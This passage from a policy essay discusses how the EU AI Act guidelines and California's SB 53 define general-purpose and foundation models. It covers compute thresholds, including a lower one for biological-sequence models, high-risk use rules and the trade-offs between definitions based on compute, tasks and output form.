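The European Commission says that its guidelines provide legal certainty, but it also calls the test "not an absolute rule" and says that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines give companies with typical models a fairly certain answer, but the makers of a model like CLIP or a biological model still have to argue about how many distinct tasks it performs.

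A more serious criticism is that generality is the wrong thing to regulate if narrow models can also be dangerous. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) reports that Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, pointed out that specialized models can escape the general-purpose rules despite exceeding the compute threshold. The criticism also applies to SB 53, because its compute threshold covers only foundation models. The California legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, but mentioned only foundation models.

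A narrow model that falls outside the EU AI Act's general-purpose rules can still fall under its separate rules for high-risk uses, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. These rules will apply from December 2027, even to a program that only ranks job applicants. A broad system can also fall under them. Draft guidance that Mayer Brown describes treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding them. This partly solves the old problem that a system like GPT-3 had no intended purpose.

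These rules don't fully answer the criticism, because a model that designs dangerous proteins may not be part of any product or use on the high-risk list. A compute threshold for models trained on a particular kind of data would address this more directly, without requiring anyone to decide whether those models are general. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

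The Commission will review its guidelines when experience or changes in technology make it necessary. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. This annual review does not cover the definition of a foundation model, which contains the conditions about generality.

The AGORA text also directs the department to favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on compute meets the first two aims, but outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own figure. Outsiders can test which tasks a released model performs, but these tests aren't simple and can't be run before training. A definition based on the form of a model's output meets all three aims, since developers choose the form in advance and anyone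 can observe it later. Used alone, however, it would put a transcription program in the same class as a chatbot because both produce text.
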